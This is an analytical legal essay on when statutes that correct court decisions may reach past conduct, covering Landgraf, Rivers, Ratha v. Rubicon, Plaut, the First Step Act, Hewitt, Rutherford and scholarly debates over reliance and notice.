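The footnote is defensible as an account of what judges may do. If the Supreme Court could apply its readings only from the date of decision, it would be setting effective dates, which is Congress's job. The footnote is less convincing as a description of how people experienced the law. An employer in Ohio who asked a lawyer in 1986 whether section 1981 covered firing would have heard that it did. Footnote 12 makes that advice wrong in hindsight, although no lawyer could have known it then.

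If courts can apply a reading of a statute to past events because the reading only explains existing law, Congress might claim that a corrective statute also only explains existing law and so applies to past events. Legislatures therefore have a reason to word these statutes carefully.

### Clarification or change

Clarifying amendments are the main way around the asymmetry. The argument is that an amendment stating what the law already meant attaches no new consequence to past events, so it has no retroactive effect and the presumption against retroactivity does not apply.

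*Rivers* offers little support for this idea. The Court quoted a standard treatise on statutes, which said that when a legislature passes a law to correct a judicial interpretation, the law's effect, if any, "is prospective only." The lower federal courts were more receptive. In *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources, LLC*, Judge Graber (2026) cites several decisions of her own court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. That court held in 2000 that clarifying legislation faced no presumption against retroactivity, and in 2016 that courts did not need to apply *Landgraf* to such legislation.

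To use such a rule, a court has to tell a clarification from a change, and judges have relied on several kinds of evidence:

- *What Congress called the amendment.* The Fourth and Eleventh Circuits, as well as the Ninth, have given weight to a statement that an amendment clarifies existing law.
- *Whether the old text was ambiguous.* Congress can clarify words that had two reasonable meanings. If they had only one, a different meaning is a change.
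- *Whether courts disagreed.* In 2017 the Fifth Circuit refused to apply an amendment to past conduct, partly because no conflict among the courts had prompted Congress to pass it.
- *Timing.* The Ninth Circuit once treated a response within 15 months of a disputed reading as quick enough to suggest clarification. It took a six-month delay before another amendment came into force as a sign that Congress did not mean it to cover the past.

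None of this is conclusive, and the label is probably the easiest to abuse. If Congress lowered Title VII's threshold from 15 workers to 10 and called it a "clarifying amendment," it would still be changing the law, and an employer with 12 workers could not have known about the change beforehand.

A "clarifying" label also comes from a later Congress than the one that enacted the statute. Members who vote on an amendment in 2023 may have strong views about a statute from 2008, but many of them did not write it. The Supreme Court has said that later legislation declaring the meaning of an earlier statute deserves "great weight," but the courts have the final say on what the earlier statute meant. A member can also vote for a "clarifying" amendment without noticing that it might expose someone to liability for events ten years earlier. The presumption against retroactivity exists partly to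 prevent that.

### Ratha: Congress answers an appeals court

In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide how much weight to give a statute's "clarifying" label. The plaintiffs were seven Cambodian villagers who had gone to work in Thai seafood factories. According to their lawsuit, recruiters promised them competitive pay and free housing, but between 2010 and 2012 the factories paid them less than agreed, charged them for housing and confiscated their passports. The police arrested workers who left without a passport.

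One factory belonged to a Thai company, Phatthana, whose owner had founded Rubicon Resources to help sell its seafood in the United States. In October 2011 Walmart, concerned about working conditions, rejected 14 containers of shrimp that Rubicon was trying to sell. By February 2012 Rubicon knew that one of the villagers, Keo Ratha, had told a newspaper about forced labor at the factory. It paused its efforts to sell to Walmart and resumed them in July, but it sold none of Phatthana's shrimp in the United States during the period the case covered.

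That failure became Rubicon's best defense. Federal law let victims of forced labor sue the perpetrator or anyone who "knowingly benefits" from taking part in a venture that uses it. The villagers sued in 2016 and lost without a trial in 2017. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel affirmed in 2022 because Rubicon had gained nothing and the statute did not let victims sue over an attempt to benefit.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 5, 2022. Fifteen days later, three senators proposed adding the words "or attempts or conspires to benefit" to the statute. The Senate passed the amendment the same day, and the President signed it on January 5, 2023. Its heading was "Technical and clarifying update to civil remedy," and it contained no instruction about past conduct.

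The villagers asked the trial court to reopen their case. It refused, and a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision in 2024. An en banc panel of 11 Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the case and ruled for the villagers, six to five.

All 11 judges rejected the court's old exception for clarifying amendments. They agreed that *Landgraf* governs every civil statute, whatever Congress calls it, and that the amendment would have retroactive effect here because it increased Rubicon's liability for past conduct. The presumption against retroactivity therefore applied, and the judges disagreed only about whether Congress had clearly overcome it.

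### How the majority found a clear intention

Graber relied on the combination of the clarifying label, the old statute's ambiguity, a conflict among the appeals courts, and the speed of Congress's response.

She thought the label was informative because Congress had chosen it deliberately. Congress had called earlier changes to the same law "enhancements," and it knew that the Ninth Circuit had long treated "clarifying" as a signal that an amendment covered past events. By using the word, Congress was speaking to the court "in our own language."

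The argument about ambiguity depends on how several sections fit together. One makes it a crime to knowingly benefit from forced labor. Another punishes an attempt in the same way as the completed crime. A third lets victims sue over any violation of the chapter. Graber argued that these sections, read together, could already have let victims sue over an attempt to benefit, though the panel's narrower reading was also plausible.

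Graber found support for the broader reading in a 2017 First Circuit decision and a 2019 Fourth Circuit decision. Congress had left both alone, but within seven months of the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion rejecting that reading, it added the words the court had found missing. It did so with little discussion, and Graber thought that an entirely new form of liability would have attracted more debate.

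The majority also saw less unfairness than usual because trying to profit from forced labor was already a crime, and the amendment affected only whether victims could sue over it. However, workplace sexual harassment was already illegal in *Landgraf*, and the Supreme Court still refused to apply a new damages remedy to it. The existing criminal ban makes the result easier to accept, but it is weak evidence of what Congress intended.

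### The dissent

Judge Consuelo Callahan, writing for the dissenters, thought *Rivers* settled the question. In *Rivers*, the Supreme Court had assumed that Congress disapproved of *Patterson* and considered it wrongly decided, and had still found no clear intention to cover earlier cases. Callahan argued that the same assumptions about the villagers' case should lead to the same result, and that Congress could have said so in a sentence if it had wanted the amendment to apply to past conduct.

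She also saw nothing to clarify. In her reading of the old statute, victims could sue perpetrators, including people who had only attempted a crime, and those who knowingly benefited. They could not sue someone who only tried to benefit, unless they accused that person of being a perpetrator. The First and Fourth Circuit cases were about perpetrators, so she saw no conflict. She wrote that the villagers might have been able to sue Rubicon as the perpetrator of an attempted crime, but they had not made that claim. The majority also disagreed with her about this, because the two sides had argued over attempts before the trial court.

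Callahan was also unpersuaded by the timing of the amendment, which came nearly a year after the panel first ruled. Although it came soon after the Supreme Court refused to take the case, the villagers' petition had expressly left out their claim that Rubicon tried to benefit. She suspected that the timing reflected the plaintiffs' litigation strategy and perhaps their lobbying, not the intentions of Congress.

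Her sharpest criticism was that the majority had overruled the old clarification cases and then reused their reasoning, which she compared to "building a new house with rotten wood." The Washington Legal Foundation had filed a brief urging the court to follow *Landgraf*, and its *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources LLC* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the court simply moved its old analysis to a new third step.

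Graber's best reply concerns Congress's expectations. If a court has held for decades that a certain word makes a statute retroactive, and Congress uses that word while correcting that court, it is reasonable to infer that Congress meant the correction to be retroactive. An overruled case can still be evidence of what its readers believed. But this inference requires being fairly confident that someone in Congress was following Ninth Circuit doctrine just before Christmas, and *Rivers* requires an intention that clearly appears. The dissent seems closer to *Rivers*, though the villagers had one advantage over the mechanics, because Congress had not recently passed a version of their amendment with an express retroactivity clause and then dropped the clause.

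### Reopening the villagers' case

The decision that the amendment covered conduct in 2012 was not enough to help the villagers, because they already had a final judgment against them. Congress had not ordered the courts to reopen that judgment, and such an order would have raised a constitutional problem. The villagers relied instead on Rule 60(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside its own judgment in extraordinary circumstances.

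A change in the law can qualify, but it doesn't do so automatically. The Ninth Circuit considers six factors:

1. what kind of legal change it was, including whether it resolved an unsettled question;
2. how diligently the losing side pursued the matter;
3. how far the parties have relied on the judgment being final;
4. how long the losing side waited before asking;
5. how closely the change relates to the judgment;
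6. whether reopening the case would show disrespect to another court system.

The trial judge had found that the villagers were diligent and prompt, that reliance favored neither side, and that the last factor was irrelevant. But he had counted the nature of the change and its connection to the judgment heavily against them, because he thought the amendment applied only to the future. He had also ruled against them in 2017 on two other grounds, concluding that they had not shown that Rubicon took part in a trafficking venture, or that it knew or should have known about the trafficking.

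The majority rejected both reasons. The judge had required proof that Rubicon helped operate or manage the venture, but a company can participate in a venture without running it. Rubicon had also advertised that it controlled "every aspect of production." As for knowledge, the company had tried to sell the shrimp to Walmart months after learning of Ratha's report. Once the majority had rejected those reasons, four of the six factors favored reopening the case and none weighed against it.

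Callahan thought the majority should not have examined those reasons, because under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, an appeal from a refusal to reopen a judgment does not allow review of the judgment itself. Graber replied that the trial judge had relied on his earlier reasons when he refused, so examining them was part of reviewing the refusal. One of the five dissenters did not join this part of Callahan's opinion because he thought retroactivity was enough to decide the case.

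The villagers won another chance to prove their claims but were not awarded damages. The ruling did not take effect at once because the Ninth Circuit stayed its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect, on March 10, according to Rubicon Resources' *Application for a 60-Day Extension of Time* (2026). The company petitioned the Supreme Court for review on July 20, in No. 26-105, according to Fryszman (2026), a lawyer for the villagers. The advocacy group Public Citizen joined the villagers' legal team and drafted their brief opposing the petition. If the Court refused to hear the case, the Ninth Circuit's decision would stand. If it heard the case, it could decide whether a word in a heading can meet the standard it set in *Rivers*.

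### An Illinois correction that reduced damages

Corrective statutes do not always favor the people who were harmed. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts how companies collect fingerprints and similar data, and allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a claim arises each time a company scans someone's fingerprint without the required consent. A worker who used a fingerprint to clock in and out for 250 days could therefore claim $500,000 for 500 scans at the lower rate.

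The Illinois legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. The worker's claim for those scans would fall from $500,000 to $1,000.

Illinois has its own rule, set by a general state law, for when the legislature has not said which cases a new statute covers. Procedural changes apply to pending cases, and substantive changes do not. In *Clay v. Union Pacific* (April 2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied this rule and held that the amendment governed lawsuits already under way. The plaintiffs could still sue over scans from before August 2024, but for far less money.

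A strict presumption against retroactivity hurt the mechanics in *Rivers* but would have helped these plaintiffs. A court's reading had made their claims valuable, and they wanted that reading to keep governing past events after the legislature had rejected it.

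## Final judgments, sentences being served and other limits on reaching back

The disputes so far have mostly been about what Congress wanted. When its wishes are clear, the remaining question is whether it has the power to carry them out, and that depends largely on how far a case has progressed. A corrective statute might reach any of the following:

1. *Later conduct.* Every corrective statute covers this, unless the legislature postpones it.
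2. *Later trials about earlier conduct.* Congress can change the procedure for these, and courts often apply such changes without an instruction.
3. *Pending cases.* Congress can apply new civil rights and liabilities to them if it says so clearly.
4. *Expired claims.* Congress can revive a civil claim after the deadline for suing has passed.
5. *Final judgments.* The Constitution prevents Congress from ordering federal courts to reopen most of these.
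6. *Punishments already being served.* The Constitution forbids the legislature to make them harsher. Whether to make them milder is the legislature's choice.

Until a judgment in a civil case becomes final, whether a new law applies retroactively is mostly the legislature's choice. A retroactive civil law must also satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, but Congress usually needs only a rational and legitimate purpose.

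### Backdated statutes and expired claims

Congress sometimes backdates an override to the date of the decision it corrects. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that parents who won disputes under a federal special education law could not recover attorney's fees under that law. Congress overrode the decision in 1986 and allowed fees in proceedings that were pending on the day of the ruling or began later.

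The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009 also reaches back to a fixed date. Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama, sued because the company had paid her less than men in the same job. In May 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late, because the deadline ran from each decision about her pay and not from each smaller paycheck that followed. Congress overrode the ruling in January 2009 and made the Act effective as if it had passed on May 28, 2007, the day before the decision. The Act applies to pay discrimination claims pending on or after that date.

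Ledbetter herself recovered nothing, although the Act's wording might seem to include her because her claim was still pending on May 28, 2007. The Court ruled against her the next day, and the judgment against her had been final for well over a year when the Act passed. Congress had not told courts to reopen such judgments and had no power to.

People who never sued are easier to help. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that a legislature can extend a civil deadline even after it has run out. But in *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Court held that a state could not revive a criminal prosecution once the time limit for bringing it had expired.

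### Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm

The leading case on final judgments is *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995). In 1987 a group of investors sued a Kentucky horse-breeding business in federal court, alleging fraud in the sale of its stock. Federal courts at the time borrowed the deadline for such suits from state law. On June 20, 1991, before the case reached trial, the Supreme Court set a single national deadline of one year from discovering the fraud and three years from the fraud itself. It applied this deadline to pending suits. The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit in August, they did not appeal, and the judgment became final 30 days later.

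In December Congress restored the old deadlines for suits filed before the ruling. One clause covered suits that were still pending. Another required courts to reinstate suits they had dismissed under the new deadline, if the suits met the old one and the plaintiffs asked within 60 days. The investors met these conditions, but the judge held the clause unconstitutional and refused to reinstate their suit. The Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two.

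Justice Scalia wrote for six of the seven. Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts the power to decide cases conclusively, subject only to review by higher courts. Colonial and early state legislatures had often set aside court judgments and ordered new trials, and Scalia argued that the framers separated legislative from judicial power partly to end this practice. Congress can change the law, but it cannot declare that a different law governed a case the courts have finally decided.

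Scalia wrote that the prohibition is "violated 40 times over when 40 final judgments are legislatively dissolved," so it did not matter that Congress had acted for a whole class of cases. It also did not matter that Congress might have been right about the deadline.

The investors objected, reasonably, that Congress itself sets the time limit for an appeal, so the line between a pending case and a final judgment seemed an odd place for a constitutional barrier. Scalia replied that Article III creates a single hierarchy of courts. While an appeal is still possible, the judiciary as a whole has not finished with the case, and the last court to rule must apply the law as it then stands. Once the appeals are over or the time for them has passed, the judgment is the judiciary's last word on the case.

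Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but wanted a narrower rule. He objected to this clause because it reopened closed cases, applied only to the past and affected very few people. A congressional hearing had listed just 15 dismissed suits. He thought a more general law that also governed future cases might raise a different question.

Justice Stevens, who had written *Landgraf*, dissented with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He thought Congress had simply repaired a flaw in the Court's new deadline, its failure to exempt suits already under way. No defendant could have relied on that deadline before the Court announced it. Stevens also disputed the majority's statement that it knew of no earlier law like this one. He cited an 1830 statute that had let the government reopen land judgments based on forged evidence, including one in favor of a man who did not exist. The majority thought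 that example irrelevant because the judgment came from a territorial court, which did not exercise Article III power.

Under *Plaut*, people can benefit from filing hopeless appeals. The investors had no serious argument left after June 1991, so they accepted the dismissal. Plaintiffs who appealed anyway got the old deadline back if their appeals were still undecided in December. Scalia acknowledged that constitutional rules have "unhappy consequences" when a legislature acts too late, but he did not think this made the rule wrong.

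### Which judgments can still change

The rule in *Plaut* limits what Congress can command federal courts to do, so judgments can still be reopened in several other ways. Courts can reopen their own judgments in extraordinary circumstances, as the Ninth Circuit did for the villagers in *Ratha*. Congress can also set conditions for future judgments. For example, it could pass a law today that lets courts reopen future default judgments within 90 days, because that condition would be part of each judgment from the start.

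Congress has more freedom when the government won the original case. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a court to rehear a Sioux claim for compensation from the United States, even though the government had already won. Any litigant can give up the benefit of a judgment in its favor, and Congress had done this on the government's behalf.

Congress can also change the law behind an existing injunction, and the court then has to adjust the order. None of this directly limits state legislatures, because Article III governs only federal courts. Whether a state legislature can reopen a state judgment depends mainly on that state's constitution.

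### Five dismissed workers

Suppose a federal statute forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting safety problems. The Supreme Court reads it to cover demotions but not dismissals, and a year later Congress overrides that reading. Before the Court's decision, a company dismissed four workers for reporting a faulty machine. A month after the override takes effect, it dismisses a fifth worker, Ana, for reporting the same machine.

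Ben has sued and is waiting for trial. Carla lost because of the Court's reading and has appealed. Dev's lawyer told him the decision had made a lawsuit pointless, so he let the filing deadline pass. Elena sued before any of them, lost for the same reason as Carla and did not appeal.

| Worker | Stage when the override takes effect | Congress says nothing about past conduct | Congress covers pending cases | Congress also orders courts to reopen final judgments |
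|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not yet dismissed | Gains | Gains | Gains |
| Ben | Waiting for trial | Does not gain | Gains | Gains |
| Carla | On appeal | Does not gain | Gains | Gains |
| Dev | Deadline passed | Does not gain | Does not gain | Does not gain |
| Elena | Final judgment | Does not gain | Does not gain | Does not gain, because the order is unconstitutional |

The broadest statute helps no more of these workers than the one covering pending cases. Congress could help Dev by adding a clause that revives expired claims, but it could not use a similar clause to undo the final judgment against Elena. She would then be worse off than Dev because she sued promptly and he never sued. She could still ask the judge to reopen her case, and Congress could pay her from public funds. If her employer had been a federal agency, Congress could also have given up the agency's judgment against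 her.

If Congress had changed only the procedure for these trials, Ben could probably benefit even if the statute did not mention pending cases, because his trial has not happened yet.

### Harsher and milder punishment

The Constitution is much stricter about retroactive criminal punishment. Its ban on ex post facto laws, which binds both Congress and the states, forbids new or harsher punishment for past acts but allows milder punishment. The ban has applied only to criminal law since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), a dispute over a will in which the Connecticut legislature had set aside a court's decision and ordered a new hearing.

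For example, suppose the maximum sentence for burglary is ten years on the day someone breaks into a house. If before the trial the legislature raises the maximum to 15 years, the judge still cannot impose more than ten. If the legislature lowers it to five, the Ex Post Facto Clause allows the lower maximum to apply to the burglar but does not require it.

Congress has set a default for this second situation. As the Supreme Court explained in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), a general federal statute ties the sentence to the penalties in force when the person committed the crime. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a reduction helps only people who offend after it takes effect. Unlike the presumption in a case like *Landgraf*, which protects a defendant from a new burden, this default keeps an old burden in place after Congress has decided it is too heavy for future offenders.

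Congress can apply a sentence reduction even to people already in prison, although their sentences are part of final judgments. This is compatible with *Plaut*, perhaps because the government brings the prosecution and Congress can give up judgments in the government's favor.

### Where the First Step Act drew the line

The First Step Act of 2018, a large reform of federal sentencing, let courts reduce sentences that people were already serving for certain crack cocaine offenses, but not for repeated gun charges.

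In changing the gun charges, the 2018 Act overrode *Deal v. United States* (1993). Federal law adds a mandatory sentence of at least five years for using or possessing a gun in connection with a violent or drug trafficking crime. Each "second or subsequent conviction" carried 25 more years. In *Deal*, the Supreme Court held that this phrase included additional counts in the same trial, so a first-time offender with three such counts faced at least 55 years for them, on top of the sentence for the underlying crimes. The Act reserved the 25-year penalty for people who already had a final conviction for this offense.

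Congress also applied the lower penalties to earlier crimes if "a sentence for the offense has not been imposed" by the date of enactment, December 21, 2018. Earlier versions of the bill would have helped at least some people who had already been sentenced. In a part of her *Hewitt* opinion that only two other justices joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described the final version as a compromise that spared judges from imposing the old penalties in new cases while protecting finality and sparing the courts a wave of extra litigation.

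The compromise left a gap for people whose sentences were vacated (cancelled) after the Act passed. Tony Hewitt and two codefendants had committed bank robberies, and each originally received more than 325 years in prison. They were serving reduced sentences of 285 to 305 years when the Act passed. A later Supreme Court decision undermined some of their gun convictions, so the trial court vacated their sentences and resentenced each man under the old penalties to at least 130 years. The remaining gun counts accounted for 105 of those years, with one term of five years and four of 25. Under the new law, five counts would carry a minimum of 25 years in total.

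The prisoners argued that they now had no sentence, so the new penalties should apply. The government agreed, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the ruling below. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the prisoners, five to four. Justice Jackson relied partly on the verb tense. Congress wrote "has" been imposed rather than "had" been imposed, which suggested a sentence that still counts. She compared it to a rule that lets athletes call themselves Olympic champions if they have been awarded a gold medal. A sprinter who loses her medal for doping can no longer use the title. The law also generally treats a vacated judgment as if it had never existed.

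Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that Congress had chosen a specific date, December 21, 2018. All three men were serving valid sentences that day, he argued, and a court's decision to cancel those sentences years later could not change that. His reading fits the words "as of such date of enactment" better, but the majority's makes more sense of the compromise, because Congress wanted to avoid reopening settled sentences and the courts had already reopened these for another reason.

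### Rutherford and Carter

Most people serving these long sentences never get a new hearing, so some tried compassionate release, which lets a judge shorten a prison term for "extraordinary and compelling reasons." Until 2018, only the Bureau of Prisons could ask for it. According to The Marshall Project's *How The Supreme Court Is Tightening Early Prison Release*, a 2013 government report found an average of 24 releases a year. The First Step Act then let prisoners file their own requests.

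Daniel Rutherford committed two armed robberies in 2003, when he was 25, and took a watch and about $1,300 worth of other jewelry and cash. Nobody was hurt. He was sentenced to 42 and a half years, including a mandatory minimum of 32 years for two gun counts. Johnnie Carter took part in a series of bank robberies in 2007 and was sentenced to 70 years, including a mandatory minimum of 57 years for three gun counts. His accomplices pleaded guilty and received between 10 and 23 years. Under today's law, the minimum for the gun counts would be 14 years for Rutherford and 21 for Carter.

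Congress had left the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to define what counts as extraordinary and compelling. In 2023 the Commission decided that judges could consider a change in the law if the prisoner had an unusually long sentence and had served at least ten years of it. The gap between that sentence and the one likely under the new law also had to be "gross," and the judge had to consider the prisoner's individual circumstances.

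On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected this policy by six votes to three in *Rutherford v. United States*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the gap was not extraordinary, because reductions in criminal penalties normally do not help people already sentenced, and not compelling, because Congress had deliberately chosen to leave those sentences alone. She added that compassionate release had traditionally depended on personal circumstances such as illness, age and family emergencies.

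Rutherford and Carter had given other reasons besides the gap. Carter, for example, cited his rehabilitation, family ties and good conduct in prison. Barrett answered that an impermissible reason does not become permissible when combined with others. Otherwise, she argued, a judge who thought a mandatory minimum too harsh could treat its severity as a reason for release. The Commission could help define the phrase, but its definition had to be consistent with the statute.

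In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress had given the Commission the leading role in defining the phrase, so the Court should have asked only whether its policy was reasonable. She also thought Barrett's point about ordinary events would rule out age and illness, which judges may consider even though everyone ages and most people fall ill. In her view, a combination of ordinary facts can be extraordinary.

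Sotomayor's best argument is that in 2018 Congress declined to shorten every existing prisoner's sentence automatically, but did not forbid judges to consider the change in individual cases. It amended the compassionate release statute in the same Act without adding any such restriction. She also cited figures suggesting that judges had used the policy sparingly. In fiscal year 2024, they granted 481 of the 3,015 requests for compassionate release they ruled on, and 98 of those grants relied on a change in the law.

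Barrett's argument from Congress's choice is more persuasive than her argument from the dictionary. A judge who releases someone solely because of the new penalties would undo the line Congress drew. A judge who counts the penalties as one factor among several is less clearly doing that. Even the government accepted that once a prisoner qualifies for another reason, such as a terminal illness, the judge may consider the gap between the old and new penalties when deciding how much to shorten the sentence.

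### Prisoners whom judges had already released

*Rutherford* interpreted an existing statute, so it also governs release orders that judges issued before May 2026, if those orders can still be challenged. The Court's stricter reading can therefore apply to people who have already left prison, even though Congress's milder penalties did not apply to people already serving time. The Ex Post Facto Clause probably does not protect those who were released, because they would be returning to serve the sentences that the law required when they committed their crimes.

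*A freed man faces life back in prison* (Whitehurst, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the case of Patrick Dewayne Smith. He received a mandatory life sentence for a nonviolent drug conspiracy because of earlier drug convictions, and a judge released him in 2024 after 13 years. In September 2026 prosecutors challenged his release, citing the Supreme Court's decision. They pointed out that he would face at least 25 years even under current law. The judge had therefore been more lenient with him than Congress was with new offenders.

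The first released prisoners may soon be sent back. On November 23, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ordered a lower court to reinstate Rodney Taylor's life sentence for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, according to Reason's *He served 22 years of a 60-year sentence and rebuilt his life* (2026). Taylor had served 21 years before his release in 2025. The ruling is bad news for Richard Daniel, a Florida construction worker who served 22 years of a 60-year mandatory sentence, because the government's appeal against his release had been on hold until the court decided Taylor's case.

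The sentencing reform group FAMM counts 13 people in this position, including Taylor and Daniel. A June report, Johnson (2026), *This man is a bus driver and grandfather*, estimates about a dozen. Judges had freed dozens of people under the Commission's policy, so most seem safe, probably because the government did not appeal in time or at all. As with the investors in *Plaut*, a person's position can depend on whether someone filed an appeal.

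A new request based on the same change in the law would not help. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) told another prisoner that he "would fare no better" if he applied again after the Supreme Court's decision. The President can still shorten any of these sentences through clemency, without a court finding extraordinary and compelling reasons. A White House official told Whitehurst in October that the administration was reviewing developments.

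## Arguments for and against correcting the past

Most of the judges in these cases were deciding what Congress had done, or what it had the power to do. Whether a legislature should reach back at all is a separate question. The usual argument against it has five premises:

1. People must be able to find out what the law is before they act.
2. They rely on it when they make plans.
3. A burden added afterwards defeats that reliance.
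4. A legislature that can reach into the past may use this power against people it dislikes.
5. Disputes have to end at some point.

These premises are most convincing when a statute punishes something that was lawful at the time, but corrective statutes often do something milder. The harassment of Barbara Landgraf was already illegal, and the law only failed to provide damages for it. Roadway fired its two mechanics nearly three years before the Supreme Court adopted the reading of section 1981 that later protected the company.

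### Notice

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, counts retroactive legislation among eight ways to fail to make law, since nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet. Kahan, in *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking*, describes a similar argument as the standard defense of the ban on retroactive crimes, namely that people have fair notice if the state punishes only violations of existing rules.

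The legal blog Ius et Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* quotes Fuller as accepting that a retroactive law can be an "indispensable" curative measure, even though it leaves people uncertain about their rights. The law Congress passed to rescue the California settlers, who had bought land under a void grant, seems to fit that description. Stephen Munzer, another legal philosopher, also allowed exceptions. In a passage that the Supreme Court quoted in *Landgraf*, he called the rule of law a "defeasible entitlement" to live under rules fixed publicly in advance. A defeasible entitlement is one that other considerations can outweigh.

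The rule against discrimination at work had been public since 1964, so employers in the 1980s knew what they were supposed to do, but not that they might later owe damages for breaking the rule. This matters little to an employer that intends to obey. An employer that would break the law if the penalty were low enough has more reason to object, but its complaint about surprise is not very sympathetic.

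USI had a stronger objection. Landgraf wanted damages from it for her coworker's conduct, on the principle that employers answer for what their employees do. But the company had stopped the harassment promptly once its personnel manager knew, which was enough to avoid liability under the old law. Landgraf's immediate supervisor, however, had already failed to act on her complaints. If USI had expected to pay damages, it might have trained its supervisors to pass on such complaints.

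Roadway had no such complaint, since the courts in its region already applied section 1981 to firing in 1986. An employer that fired someone late in 1990 is a harder case, because *Patterson* was then the law. But by then both houses of Congress had passed the 1990 bill, which included a clause reaching back to the day *Patterson* was decided. In tax cases, the Supreme Court has found that taxpayers had notice when the proposals Congress was debating included a retroactive date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026). The 1990 bill was a weaker warning because it was vetoed, but a careful employer would still have seen the risk.

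### Reliance

One of the clearest examples of reliance on a statute is a tax case that the executor of an estate lost. In October 1986 Congress let estates deduct half the proceeds from selling shares to an employee stock ownership plan, which holds a company's shares for its workers. The drafters forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. That December the executor bought 1.5 million shares for $11,206,000 and sold them to the company's plan two days later for $10,575,000. He accepted the $631,000 loss because the deduction cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million.

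A year later Congress closed the loophole and backdated the change to October 1986. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *United States v. Carlton* (1994) because Congress had reasonably corrected a mistake and had acted promptly. The Court refused to treat reliance on the old law or lack of notice as decisive, and it remarked that "tax legislation is not a promise," as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

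The executor had broken no law, and he lost money because he trusted the statute. An employer that tolerated harassment would struggle to show a comparable loss from relying on the old law. Yet the Court in *Landgraf* protected employers because Congress had not clearly made the new law retroactive. How much someone relied on the old law therefore does not determine who wins. Congress can override even strong reliance by clearly making a law retroactive, and without such a statement the presumption against retroactivity protects even people who may not have relied on the old law at all.

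Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, doubts that reliance on existing law deserves protection. He argues that the idea is circular. Employers would expect and plan for whatever courts normally did, whether that was applying new remedies to past conduct or refusing to, so we can't use their expectations to decide which practice is better.

He also points out that prospective laws upset plans all the time. An investor might put money into a project that will pay out evenly over 30 years, only for the tax rules to change after the first year. The change is prospective, but it affects 29 years of returns. Fuller had made much the same point decades earlier, writing that if the law protected everyone who had relied on it from any change, "the whole body of our law would be ossified forever."

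Kaplow would look at incentives instead. He compares legal change to flooding. If the government pays for all flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, and a firm promise never to apply new liability to past conduct could have a similar effect. Suppose a company could spend $20,000 to prevent harassment that would otherwise do $100,000 of harm to a worker. The law provides no damages, but the company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Congress will add them.

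- If the new damages would cover past conduct, the company's expected liability is 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000, so prevention is cheaper.
- If they would cover only later conduct, its expected liability for this harassment is zero, so it saves $20,000 by doing nothing.

This works only if the company thinks ahead about what Congress might do, and many small employers surely do not. It also assumes that the new law is an improvement. Kaplow states that assumption explicitly and accepts that shielding people from a bad reform can be useful.

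*Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* raises the more basic objection that this kind of theory treats a change in the law like a change in the facts, and it defends the older view of legal change. The objection has some force, since a legislature owes people reasons for a new burden, while nobody has to justify a flood to its victims. But it does not remove the circularity, because the people burdened still need an argument for expecting protection other than having had it before.

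Fisch (1997), in *Retroactivity and Legal Change*, takes a middle position. She argues that courts and legislatures should avoid retroactive changes where the law is settled, because reliance is strongest there, but that retroactivity may be more appropriate where the law is already in flux. On this approach, USI has a reasonable case against retroactivity, because Title VII had offered the same narrow range of remedies for two decades. Roadway's case is much weaker, because the settled view in 1986 was against it, and after *Patterson* the law was unstable while Congress tried to replace the decision.

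Kaplow replies that it is hard to say which laws are settled. He adds that the law rarely changes without warning, so even a settled rule starts to look unsettled before a legislature replaces it. He also thinks Fisch has not shown why people should be able to count on protection even when the law is stable. As a practical guide, though, her test seems better than a blanket presumption, because courts applying it must at least consider whether anyone had good reason to trust the old rule.

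People other than employers also rely on law. Eskridge (2023), in *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, calls reliance the "dark matter" of American legal interpretation and includes reliance by society and public officials. The mechanics relied on their appeals court's reading of section 1981 when they sued. Someone might object that they should have known the Supreme Court could reject that reading. Kozel (2013), in *Precedent and Reliance*, considers a similar argument, that people who fail to guard against a change in precedent may forfeit any claim to protection. If the objection holds against the mechanics, it also holds against an employer that relied on *Patterson*.

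### Unpopular targets and favored ones

In *Landgraf* the Court worried that political pressure might tempt a legislature to use retroactive laws for revenge. The risk is serious when the targets are few and hated. *Retroactive Legislation And Restoration Of The Rule Of Law* (1993) considers a new government that wants to punish the informers who worked for the police state it replaced. The informers' victims suffered real harm, but the informers' acts had been legal, so the government would have to depart from the rule of law to punish them.

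This danger is much smaller for a damages remedy that covers nearly every employer in the country than for a law Congress passes with a particular lawsuit in mind. Congress may have done the latter for the Cambodian villagers in *Ratha*, whose case was against one seafood company.

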